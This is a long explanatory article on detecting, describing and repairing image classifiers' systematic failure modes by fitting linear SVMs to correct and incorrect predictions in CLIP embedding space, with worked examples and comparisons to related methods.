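# Finding an Image Classifier's Systematic Failures as Directions in Feature Space and Generating Hard Test Images from Them

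## What is a systematic failure mode, and why does average accuracy hide it?

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Developers train a neural network to do this by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of new pictures that it labels correctly. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still repeatedly mislabel one recognisable kind of picture. Researchers call this a systematic error, or a failure mode. Since about 2019, they have worked on finding failure modes automatically, including ones that nobody thought to look for. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues at MIT treated a failure mode as a direction in the space of numbers that a network uses to represent pictures, in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in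 Latent Space* (2022).

The running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities into "old" and "young". The training photographs were chosen so that old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. The classifier learns to use gender as a clue to age, so it often labels old women "young" and young men "old", while doing well on old men and young women.

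A subpopulation is the set of images in one class that share an attribute, such as the images of women in the class "old". A failure mode is a consistent pattern of errors on a subpopulation, as opposed to mistakes scattered over the whole class. Researchers choose how much worse the classifier must do before the pattern counts. In *Domino*, a paper on a rival method, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) required accuracy inside the group to be lower than accuracy outside it by more than a margin ε, which they set at 10 percentage points for the classifiers they trained.

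### The arithmetic of an average

If 100 of 1,000 test images belong to a hard subpopulation, a two-label classifier can get only 50 of them right and still have an average accuracy of 90%, provided it gets 850 of the other 900 right (94.4%). It does no better than random guessing on the hard images, and half of its errors come from a tenth of the test set. A classifier with 100 errors spread evenly over the test set would have the same average accuracy.

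In general, if a subpopulation makes up a share $p$ of the images, then

$$A = p\,a_{\text{sub}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{rest}}$$

where $A$ is the average accuracy and the two $a$'s are the accuracies on the subpopulation and on the rest. The smaller $p$ is, the less the subpopulation weighs. If it is one image in a hundred, its accuracy could fall from 90% to zero and the average would drop by only 0.9 points. Chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy of a 90% classifier by about that much from one random set of 1,000 test images to the next.

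*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example from radiology, a classifier for collapsed lung. It was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain in the picture, and 0.77 for those without. Chest drains treat the condition, so the classifier did worse on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients.

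Audits from 2026 still find gaps of this kind. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that label faces as male or female, and one of them had 92.34% accuracy overall but 65.91% on its worst combination of demographic and photographic attributes. Some of that gap may be chance, because the lowest score among many small groups will be low partly by bad luck. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier for enlarged hearts with an accuracy of 0.87 on 22,281 test X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race and camera position, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups formed by an algorithm. In the worst group, the classifier called nearly every heart enlarged, and it was right 61% of the time because about 61% of the hearts were enlarged.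 The algorithm used the classifier's predictions as one of its inputs, which makes a group of positive predictions less surprising, but the overall accuracy of 0.87 would not have revealed that group.

### Three sources of failure modes

The faces classifier fails because of a spurious correlation: a link between an attribute and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, showed how such a link enters the classifier's probabilities by splitting them into three factors:

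$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $x_{\text{core}}$ stands for the features that determine it (wrinkles, grey hair), and $a$ is the attribute (gender). In the training set, women make up one in five old faces but half of all faces, so for a woman the middle factor is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for "old" and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for "young". If a woman's wrinkles and hair don't indicate her age, gender alone makes the odds four to one that the label is "young". Predicting "young" is therefore correct for the training set, and it goes wrong only when the classifier is used on a population in which old women are as common as old men.

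Under-representation can cause failures even without a misleading clue, because the training set has too few examples of some kind of picture for the network to learn it well. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) cites skin-lesion classifiers that do worse on darker skin, which is scarce in their training data. Rare cases are not always hard, though. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a set of bone and joint X-rays in which only 11% of the abnormal cases showed metal hardware such as screws and plates. Metal is easy to see, and the classifier's AUC was 0.98 on these cases, compared with 0.91 on abnormal cases in general. Their hip-fracture classifier caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which were both rare and faint.

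Corrupted or mislabelled images are the remaining source. In the same bone and joint set, only 60% of the cases with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", and the AUC for that disease fell to 0.76 even though it was common. Wrong labels teach the classifier the wrong answer in training and cause right answers to be counted as errors in testing. Corruption includes blur, noise and poor exposure. One classifier that Aslam and colleagues tested scored 92.78% overall but 83.38% on low-quality photographs. Such faults are hard to find because clinical records do not list them and a network's internal representation often suppresses them, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out.

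Eyuboglu and colleagues built their test cases around rare groups, correlations and noisy labels, and *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses the same three categories for chest X-rays. In real datasets, these problems can occur together. Yang and colleagues found more than one kind of imbalance in six of the twelve datasets they examined. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs with land and water backgrounds, the type of bird is spuriously correlated with the background, and the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 images.

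Random error differs from all of these because no attribute helps predict it. With a spurious correlation, the attribute predicts not only the error but also which wrong label the classifier gives, as when it labels the old woman "young". With under-representation, errors concentrate in the rare subpopulation but may be spread over several wrong labels. Bad labels or blur cause random error when they are spread evenly across a class, and cause a failure mode only when they are concentrated in one kind of image.

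Adversarial perturbations also differ from systematic failures. An attacker starts from an image that the classifier gets right and computes a change, often too small for a person to see, that makes the classifier get it wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this as optimising against the network with the same mathematical technique that trained it. In a systematic failure, the classifier gets unaltered images wrong, such as an old woman's photograph and others like it.

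### Data splits, embeddings, boundaries and image generators

Developers split their labelled images into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and keep the test set for a final measurement. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which leaves too few errors there to study, so a search for failure modes has to start from validation images. But when developers split one collection at random, the validation and test sets often carry the same spurious correlation as the training set, as Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Accuracy then stays high until the classifier is used on data from another source, and the validation set may contain very few of the images that would reveal the problem.

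To look for what a group of images has in common, a computer needs a way to compare them. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents an image, usually several hundred numbers long. One can think of it as an arrow, or vector, and similar images get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

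The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The value is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the two-number embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the value is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, produces embeddings for both text and images. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures, moving each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The embedding of a photograph of a cat on a lawn is therefore close to that of the sentence "a photo of a cat on grass", and a pattern among images can be matched to words that describe it.

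A linear boundary divides the embedding space in two. It is a straight line when each embedding has two numbers, a flat plane when it has three, and a hyperplane when it has more. The normal vector points at right angles to the boundary. For example, if the boundary is the line where both numbers are equal, its normal vector is (1, −1). Multiplying each number in an embedding by the matching number in the normal vector and adding the results gives the image's score. The score is 0.2 for (0.8, 0.6) and −0.2 for (0.6, 0.8), so the two images lie on opposite sides. Moving an embedding along the boundary doesn't change its score, and moving it along the normal vector changes the score fastest. Jain and colleagues use a linear support vector machine to place the boundary between the images of a class that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The normal vector is then the failure direction,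 with easy images towards its positive end and hard ones towards its negative end.

The last component is a diffusion model, which generates images. In training, a network receives images with noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. In a text-guided model, a representation of the prompt guides every step, so the prompt "a photo of a white cat on the grass" produces a matching image. Some diffusion models accept a CLIP embedding instead of text.

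### Why low confidence and manual inspection are poor guides

Collecting the images on which a classifier is least confident is a simpler approach, but it can miss systematic failures. A classifier gives each label a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the winning label. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) discarded the least confident predictions step by step on five datasets with known spurious correlations. Average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy on the worst-served group did not reliably improve. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the misleading clue, that group's accuracy fell, so its more confident predictions were more likely to be wrong. On three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some steps and fell at others. On the fifth, a language task, it rose from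 65% to 75% once half of all predictions were discarded, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

Yang and colleagues' formula explains much of this. A spurious attribute raises the probability of the wrong label, so the classifier is confident in its mistakes, whereas a rare attribute lowers its confidence. A list of unsure predictions should therefore catch under-representation more often than spurious correlation. Such a list is also of little use on training images, as Jain and colleagues found with the faces, because a network that fits nearly all of its training images is confident about them.

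Better measures of uncertainty may help more. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) separates uncertainty caused by ambiguous data from uncertainty in the model itself, and argues that the model's uncertainty carries information about minority groups. That is plausible, but a more elaborate estimate does not guarantee better results. Jones and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary, and got results similar to their main ones.

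Someone could also look through the errors. A radiologist did this and noticed that the missed cases of collapsed lung often had no chest drain. But success depends on who is looking, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that this approach would catch rare subpopulations. Eyuboglu and colleagues call the usual mix of manual inspection and visual explanation tools slow and prone to confirmation bias. Bissoto and colleagues consider it generally infeasible at scale, especially in medicine, where the differences that matter may be subtle.

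Finding a systematic failure also requires comparing the errors with the correct answers. If 70 of 100 misclassified cats are indoors, but so are 70% of all the cats, the classifier is no more likely to misclassify an indoor cat than any other. Fitting a boundary between the misclassified and correctly classified images makes this comparison automatically.

### Three uses of a failure direction

Jain and colleagues use the direction to detect, describe and repair failure modes. To detect one, they check how well the boundary separates right from wrong answers on images that weren't used to fit it. It can't separate scattered errors well, so a good separation suggests that the class has a failure mode. To describe the failure mode, they find the images and captions that lie furthest towards each end of the direction. In a keynote talk, co-author Aleksander Madry gave the example of cats, where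 the hard end gave "a photo of a white cat on the grass" and the easy end "a photo of a cat inside". To repair the failure mode, they give the hard images more weight in training, pick similar ones from a pool of unused photographs, or generate new ones with a diffusion model.

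## How does a linear classifier turn errors into a direction?

The method Jain and colleagues presented at ICLR 2023 needs a trained base classifier, labelled images the classifier has not trained on, and a second network to embed those images. It uses only predictions from the base classifier, so it works the same way for any classifier architecture.

### From right and wrong answers to a boundary

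Jain and colleagues give each validation image a correctness label of +1 if the base classifier was right and −1 if it was wrong. They fit a separate linear SVM for each class, using the original label ("old", "cat") only to group the images.

The face example shows why a single SVM for the whole dataset would do badly. Being a woman makes an old face hard to classify and a young face easy, so neither gender nor age alone predicts errors across the dataset. On a chart of age against gender, no straight line separates the hard faces (old women and young men) from the easy ones (old men and young women). Within the class "old", gender alone is enough to separate them.

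CLIP then embeds each image as a list of numbers, 512 of them in the version that Jain and colleagues used for most of their experiments (ViT-B/32). OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *CLIP*. Before fitting a classifier, Jain and colleagues subtract each number's average over the training images and divide the result by the number's standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Otherwise the numbers with the widest range would dominate. They call this step whitening, although full whitening would also remove the correlations between the numbers. Finally, they divide each embedding by its length, so that all embeddings have length 1 and differ only in direction.

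For a class with $n$ validation images, the SVM then finds the vector $w$ and the number $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - c_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image and $c_i$ is its correctness label. The vector $w$ has the same dimension as an embedding and is the normal vector of the boundary, while $b$ shifts the boundary away from the origin. $C$ is a positive constant that the researchers must choose.

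The first term keeps $w$ short, which widens the margin, a strip of width $2/\lVert w\rVert$ around the boundary. The second term is the hinge loss, which penalises images that lie inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary. The loss is 0 for an image on the correct side and outside the strip, 1 for an image exactly on the boundary, and higher the further an image lies on the wrong side. A large $C$ puts heavy weight on placing every image correctly, and reducing it allows some misplaced images in return for a wider strip.

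Most classifiers are right more often than they are wrong, so an SVM could keep its training loss low by predicting "right" for every image. Jain and colleagues prevent this by giving the two groups equal total weight. If the base classifier got 900 images of a class right and 100 wrong, each misclassified image counts nine times as much as a correctly classified one.

The fitted SVM gives any image a decision value:

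$$h(x) = w\cdot x + b$$

A positive $h(x)$ means the SVM predicts that the base classifier will get the image right, and a negative one means it predicts an error. Dividing $h(x)$ by the length of $w$ gives the image's signed distance from the boundary, which is negative on the hard side. The failure direction is $w$.

### An example in two dimensions

In a simplified example for the class "old", each embedding has two numbers. The first is high for faces that look male, and the second is high for faces that smile. The base classifier correctly labels two old men, with embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and mislabels two old women, with embeddings (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). All four embeddings have length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

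One face in each pair smiles, so smiling doesn't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Any weight on the second number would lengthen $w$ without reducing the hinge loss, so the SVM sets that weight to 0. By symmetry, $b$ is also 0. To avoid all hinge loss, the men have to score at least 1 and the women at most −1, which requires a first weight of at least 1/0.8 = 1.25. The SVM uses the smallest such weight, so $w$ = (1.25, 0).

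A new photograph of a smiling woman lies at (−0.6, 0.8). Its decision value is 1.25 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.75, so the SVM predicts that the base classifier will classify her as young. The photograph's distance from the boundary is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. A misclassified photograph of an old man at (0.8, 0.6) would not fit the pattern. Its decision value is 1 but its correctness label is −1, so with this boundary it would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the hinge loss.

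These numbers hold if $C$ is at least about 0.39. If $C$ is 0.1, hinge loss has so little weight in the objective that the best solution allows some, and $w$ shrinks to (0.32, 0). The direction and the ranking of the images stay the same, but the smiling woman now scores −0.19. Decision values are therefore good for ranking images within a class, but they are a poor basis for comparing a cat's −0.75 with a dog's −0.19, because the two SVMs may have used different values of $C$.

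### Why only the fit on held-out images counts

Jain and colleagues choose $C$ by two-fold cross-validation. They split a class's validation images in half, fit the SVM on one half and test it on the other, and then swap the halves. They repeat this for different values of $C$ and keep the one with the best average result. They also use that result, the cross-validation score, to measure how consistent the failure mode is:

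$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{right answers with } h>0}{\text{all right answers}} + \frac{\text{wrong answers with } h<0}{\text{all wrong answers}}\right)$$

Each fraction is a recall, the share of a group that the SVM recognises. Suppose the base classifier got 800 cats right and 200 wrong, and the SVM recognises 640 of the right answers (80%) and 140 of the wrong ones (70%). Its score is (80% + 70%)/2 = 75%. An SVM that predicted "right" for every cat would be correct 80% of the time, but its score would be (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as random guessing.

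The images have to be held out because in 512 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any small set of images, however they are labelled. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the labellings of a set of points that a flat boundary can reproduce. If the points have no special alignment, a boundary in $d$ dimensions can reproduce every labelling of up to $d + 1$ points, which here means 513 images. In their ImageNet experiments, Jain and colleagues held out a fifth of the training images for validation, or about 256 per class. An SVM could generally separate those 256 images perfectly even if their correctness labels came from coin tosses. With 1,026 images, it could still reproduce half of all possible labellings. A perfect score on the images used to fit the SVM is therefore no evidence of a failure mode. On held-out images, an SVM fitted to coin tosses would score about 50% on average.

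This problem is much less likely to affect the faces experiment, because it had 3,590 validation images in each age class, half of them from the hard subpopulation. When Jain and colleagues gave the validation set the same four-to-one imbalance as the training set, only 810 of the 4,050 old faces were women, and the SVM still picked up gender.

A high score can still be partly luck. If the base classifier gets a quarter of an ImageNet class wrong, there are only 64 errors to test on, and chance typically moves the recall on 64 errors by about 6 percentage points. With a thousand classes, some of the highest scores will come from lucky splits. The scores are also biased slightly upward, because Jain and colleagues report the same score for each class that they maximised when choosing $C$. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), which predicts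 whether a language model's code will pass its tests, avoids this bias by choosing $C$ inside the training part of each split and measuring performance on tasks not used in that choice. One could also shuffle the correctness labels and refit the SVM many times to see how high a score chance can produce.

Near-duplicates can also inflate the score. If two photographs of the same scene fall into different halves, the SVM may recognise the scene instead of a general pattern. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) describes keeping both images of a pair in the same fold for this reason, in a set of 710 paired images. The same precaution makes sense when a set of X-rays includes several from one patient.

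There is good evidence that the score reflects the strength of a failure mode when researchers create one deliberately. Jain and colleagues trained classifiers on sets of faces with increasingly strong links between age and gender, and the score rose with the strength of the link. They got a similar result with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. The average score rose as they removed more images of one subclass from the training set. Even when they removed the same share (75%) in every class, some classes scored higher than others, and more of the errors in the higher-scoring classes belonged to the depleted subclass.

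The score doesn't measure how many errors a failure mode causes. A class with only ten errors, all on images of black dogs, could score higher than a class with a hundred errors of mixed origin. A class with a low score may still have systematic errors if they follow a pattern that a flat boundary cannot capture or that the embedding leaves out.

### Why not use the classifier's own features?

Jain and colleagues tried embedding the faces with the base classifier's own features (the numbers in its last layer before the answer), since the classifier bases its decisions on these features. The resulting SVM ranked images much as the classifier's confidence did.

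The last layer of a two-label classifier computes the score for "old" minus the score for "young" as a weighted sum of features plus a constant. The classifier gets an old face right exactly when that difference is positive. Its decision boundary is therefore a flat surface in feature space that separates the old faces it gets right from those it gets wrong, and distance from that boundary measures its confidence. Rescaling the features weakens this relationship slightly, but an SVM fitted in that space will mostly recover the classifier's confidence, which is a poor guide to systematic failures.

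Memorisation makes the problem worse. The classifier fitted its training faces almost perfectly, perhaps partly by memorising the few old women among them. The features of those women would then differ from the features of old women it had never seen. The SVM fitted on the classifier's own features predicted that the classifier would be right on every training image, including those of old women, so it was useless for choosing which training images to give more weight.

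Jain and colleagues also tried Inception V3, an older image network trained on ImageNet, and it picked out the hard faces almost as well as CLIP. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from using a network trained on other data rather than from CLIP's training on language. CLIP's advantage is that its directions can also be matched to captions.

A direction can only involve attributes that the embedding represents, which matters most in specialised fields. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* compares embeddings of chest X-rays and finds that none is best for every kind of failure. Its method forms clusters instead of fitting a boundary. When the planted failure was a rare group and the embedding came from the images alone, on average 62% of the ten top-ranked images belonged to that group. Embeddings that included metadata (facts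 recorded about the image) raised this to between 74% and 91%. But when the planted failure was noisy labels, an embedding built from metadata alone produced no valid group in more than half of the runs.

Using an outside embedding also limits what one can conclude about why the base classifier fails. The SVM learns which images the classifier gets wrong without any information about how the classifier works. If women in the dataset tend to have long hair and wear lipstick, the direction will contain some of each, and one can't determine from it which the classifier relied on.

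### What a flat boundary can and cannot capture

A linear SVM on CLIP embeddings has only 513 adjustable numbers, 512 in $w$ and one in $b$. Its boundary is flat, so it has to rely on what many errors have in common, and its normal vector is the same everywhere, which gives a single direction. A more flexible classifier could draw a winding boundary around each misclassified image. This might predict errors better, but the boundary would be hard to describe and its normal vector would vary from point to point.

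A linear score only adds up the contributions of separate attributes. Suppose white fur lowers a cat's decision value by 0.3 and grass lowers it by another 0.3. A white cat on grass then gets the lowest value, even if the combination is no harder for the base classifier than white fur or grass alone. So "a photo of a white cat on the grass" may describe two separate weaknesses. A linear score also has trouble with errors at both ends of a scale. If a classifier fails on very dark and very bright photographs but does well on those in between, no single brightness threshold separates the errors. The SVM can separate them only if the embedding represents something like "badly exposed" directly.

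The most serious difficulty arises when one class has several failure modes. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies only the most prominent one. When two are about equally strong, the SVM may produce a direction between them that represents neither well.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-100 in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*. Their base classifier had an accuracy of 54.6% on the class "aquatic mammals" but only 34% on beavers and 37% on whales. The easy end of the SVM's direction matched dolphins and otters. The hard end should have matched beavers and whales, but it didn't represent either group well. A plausible geometric explanation is that a beaver on a riverbank and a whale at sea have little in common except that they are not dolphins or otters, so the direction away from dolphins and otters need not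 match any particular kind of image.

Their own method replaces the SVM with partial least squares, which finds the direction in the embeddings that varies most closely with the base classifier's loss, raw scores and correctness on each image. It then subtracts what that direction accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder to find more directions. On CIFAR-100 it detected 57.5% of the weak subclasses, compared with 45.0% for the SVM. If the test counted two weak subclasses in each of the 20 classes, partial least squares found 23 of 40 and the SVM found 18, a suggestive but not large difference.

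Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely the directions matched captions of the true subclasses. This comparison favours methods that return more directions, and an SVM returns only two, which are opposite ends of one line. Even when partial least squares was limited to two directions, its similarity score was 9.9, compared with 3.1 for the SVM. The test would have been fairer to the SVM if they had first subtracted a reference caption, as Jain and colleagues do when they compare captions with a direction.

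### Multiaccuracy: an earlier way of learning from errors

The idea of fitting a simple model to another model's errors is older than CLIP. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, used it to check whether a classifier treats some groups worse than others when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Their classifier outputs a probability $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the true label $y(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The residual, $f(x) - y(x)$, is positive when the output is too high and negative when it is too low. They call a classifier multiaccurate if

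$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[t(x)\,\bigl(f(x)-y(x)\bigr)\bigr] \le \alpha$$

for every function $t$ in some chosen collection. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the population, $\alpha$ is a small tolerance, and $t$ gives each image a value between −1 and 1. For instance, $t$ can be 1 for dark-skinned women and 0 for everyone else. The left side is then the group's average residual multiplied by its share of the population. A group that makes up 2% of the population and has an average residual of 0.4 contributes only 0.008, so a small group can suffer large errors unless the tolerance is very strict.

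Nobody can list every possible group, so Kim and colleagues fit a simple learner to the residuals. They use decision trees or ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If the learner predicts the residuals on new data better than the tolerance allows, it has found a group on which the classifier does poorly. They then shift the classifier's outputs to counteract the predicted residual and run the audit again. They also run it separately on the images the classifier assigns to each label, since false positives and false negatives may have different causes. Jain and colleagues also split the images, but by true label.

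Kim and colleagues applied this to a network that labelled faces as male or female. On a test set balanced by gender and skin type, its error rate was 9.9% overall and 39.8% for dark-skinned women. In the first round, the three largest predicted residuals were all for women, some black and some white, while the smallest were for men in suits. After one correction, the largest were all for dark-skinned women. After five rounds, the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen to 12.5%.

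Repeating the audit thus revealed a narrower failure that the first round had not isolated. One could use an SVM in the same way, by repairing the first failure mode and then fitting a new direction to the remaining errors, but the repairs that Jain and colleagues use would require retraining the base classifier between rounds. Repair can also shift errors elsewhere. In a larger and less balanced set of faces, the procedure cut the error rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised it for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it only limits how far a group's error can rise, and it allows the error to more than triple.

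They too compared embeddings, and they got the best overall results with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. For dark-skinned women in the balanced set, the final error rate was 12.5% with the autoencoder, 13.6% with the classifier's last layer and 17.0% with the layer before it. The test set contained only about 89 of these women, so the difference between 12.5% and 13.6% is one person. The result agrees with what Jain and colleagues found with the faces, but it is weak evidence by itself.

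### The same idea in language models

Researchers have since fitted linear classifiers, which they call probes, to the errors of language models. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's internal activations over the trivia questions it would answer correctly, did the same for those it would get wrong, and took the difference as a direction. The direction also predicted success on questions about cities and notable people, but it failed on mathematical word problems. It transferred to new subjects better than classifiers fitted to an outside text embedding, the reverse of what Jain and colleagues found for images. This is probably because the best activations came from layers between the middle and the end of the network, where the answer is less settled than in a classifier's last layer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi,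 Foster and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when a model reasoned for longer before answering, while a small non-linear network still reached 0.76. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that the directions for three kinds of medical error in one model were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) train four probes, rather than rely on one direction, on models that answer questions about images. One predicts whether the model recognises what is pictured, and another predicts whether it will answer correctly once it does.

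## How is a direction put into words and located in the training data?

A failure direction is a list of 512 numbers that a person can't interpret. To put it into words, Jain and colleagues use the SVM to score captions the same way it scores images, which is possible because CLIP embeds captions and images in the same space.

### Scoring a caption

Every caption for the class "cat" mentions a cat, and that shared content has no bearing on which cats are hard. Jain and colleagues therefore compare each candidate with a reference caption, a generic description that fits every image of the class, such as "a photo of a cat". If $r$ is the embedding of the reference caption and $c$ that of the candidate, the difference $c - r$ represents what the candidate adds. They rescale this difference to length 1 and compute its decision value:

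$$\hat c = \frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}, \qquad h(\hat c) = w\cdot\hat c + b$$

The caption with the lowest value describes the hard end of the direction, and the one with the highest value describes the easy end. (A formula in the paper's appendix picks the highest value for errors. That contradicts the main text and would return the easiest caption.)

In the two-dimensional example for the class "old", $w$ is (1.25, 0), $b$ is 0, and the first number is high for faces that look male. Suppose "a photo of a person" has the embedding (0, 1) and "a photo of a woman" has (−0.6, 0.8). The difference is (−0.6, −0.2), which has a length of about 0.63. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (−0.95, −0.32), so the score is 1.25 × (−0.95), or about −1.19. "A photo of a man", at (0.6, 0.8), scores about +1.19 by the same steps.

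Because of the rescaling, the score depends on the direction in which a caption differs from the reference caption, but not on how much it differs. For example, a caption at (−0.1, 0.995) is almost identical to the reference, yet it scores −1.25, lower than "a photo of a woman". Subtle attributes therefore count as much as striking ones, but a trivial change of wording can also get an extreme score if its small effect happens to lie along the direction being described.

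CLIP's text embeddings are sensitive to wording and punctuation. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, reworded 190 video-search queries and compared how several CLIP models ranked about a million video frames before and after. Paraphrases and synonyms changed the top results a lot, and even a full stop at the end of a query changed them somewhat. Scoring several wordings of each caption and averaging the results would therefore be sensible.

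### Where the candidate captions come from

Jain and colleagues built their lists of captions from templates. For the faces, they combined three adjective options ("old", "young" or none), three nouns ("person", "man" or "woman") and 33 phrases such as "who has a mustache" to make 297 captions. They took the phrases from attributes already annotated in the dataset. For cats in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they combined nine colour options with eleven settings to make 99 captions, of which "a photo of a white cat on the grass" had the lowest score.

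ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many to write a separate list of captions for each. The researchers therefore grouped the classes under 37 broader categories and used the category's name as the noun, so a tench was called a fish. They also tried to leave out absurd combinations, such as a purple lawnmower in flight, because CLIP may not embed them sensibly. Captions about other subjects are also unsuitable, because each SVM is fitted to images of a single class.

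The method can only identify a failure that a caption on the list describes. The list for cats covers colour and surroundings but not pose, lighting or how much of the picture the cat fills. If the classifier failed on curled-up cats, the SVM might find the right direction, but the top caption would describe whatever colour and setting happened to go with them. Some caption always ranks first, however poorly it fits, so the top caption is a hypothesis to check against the images at the same end of the direction.

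Among the captions for the faces, the three lowest-scoring ones for the class "old" all described a young woman, with an oval face, heavy make-up or brown hair. "Woman" is correct, because Jain and colleagues had planted the link between the class and gender. "Young" is odd for a class that contains only old people. Perhaps the classifier also fails more often on old people who look young. It is harder to judge whether the oval face means anything.

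They tested the captions more systematically on the 20 classes of CIFAR-100, after removing 75% of the training images of each class's weakest subclass. For each class, they scored five captions, one per subclass. The caption for the depleted subclass had the lowest score in 16 of the 20 classes and was among the lowest two in 19. Random guessing would have averaged 4 and 8 classes, respectively. So the scoring works well when the failure is strong and the right caption is on a short list. The test doesn't show how well it would work with a long list, or with one that lacks the right caption.

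Domino, the rival method, chooses from thousands of phrases. It groups the images into clusters, subtracts the average image embedding of the class from that of the cluster, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Jain and colleagues instead subtract one text embedding from another. When Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures in natural images, Domino ranked the name of the affected group or a synonym first for 35% of rare groups, 41% of correlations and 39% of noisy labels, and in the top ten for 57%, 55% and 49%, respectively. These rates are well below 80%, but the task was much harder.

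Jain and colleagues also ran Domino on the faces. For one cluster, its top captions were "a photo of her debut album", "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner". For the other, the captions described a compelling man, a satisfied man and a hungry man. Both methods' captions reflected gender, but Domino's were more specific. Jain and colleagues attribute this to Domino choosing the phrase closest to a cluster's average. The caption lists must also have contributed, since none of the 297 captions available to their own method named Carole Lombard, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same list.

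### Can a boundary fitted to images score text?

CLIP keeps image and text embeddings in separate regions, although it was meant to put matching images and texts close together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions, and found that the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. Each group also forms a narrow cone, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts, even when their subjects had nothing in common.

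Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues found that untrained networks map their inputs into narrow cones, with a different cone for each network, and that CLIP's training keeps the cones apart. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) disputes this explanation because the gap emerged even when training started without one. It attributes the gap to an information imbalance, in which a photograph contains far more than its caption mentions. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), nobody has yet worked out the mechanism in detail.

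For scoring captions, the shape of the gap matters more than its cause. Suppose that every text embedding equals the embedding of a matching image, $x$, minus the same vector $g$. Then

$$c - r = (x_c - g) - (x_r - g) = x_c - x_r$$

and the gap cancels. Subtracting the reference caption removes a constant gap along with the shared content.

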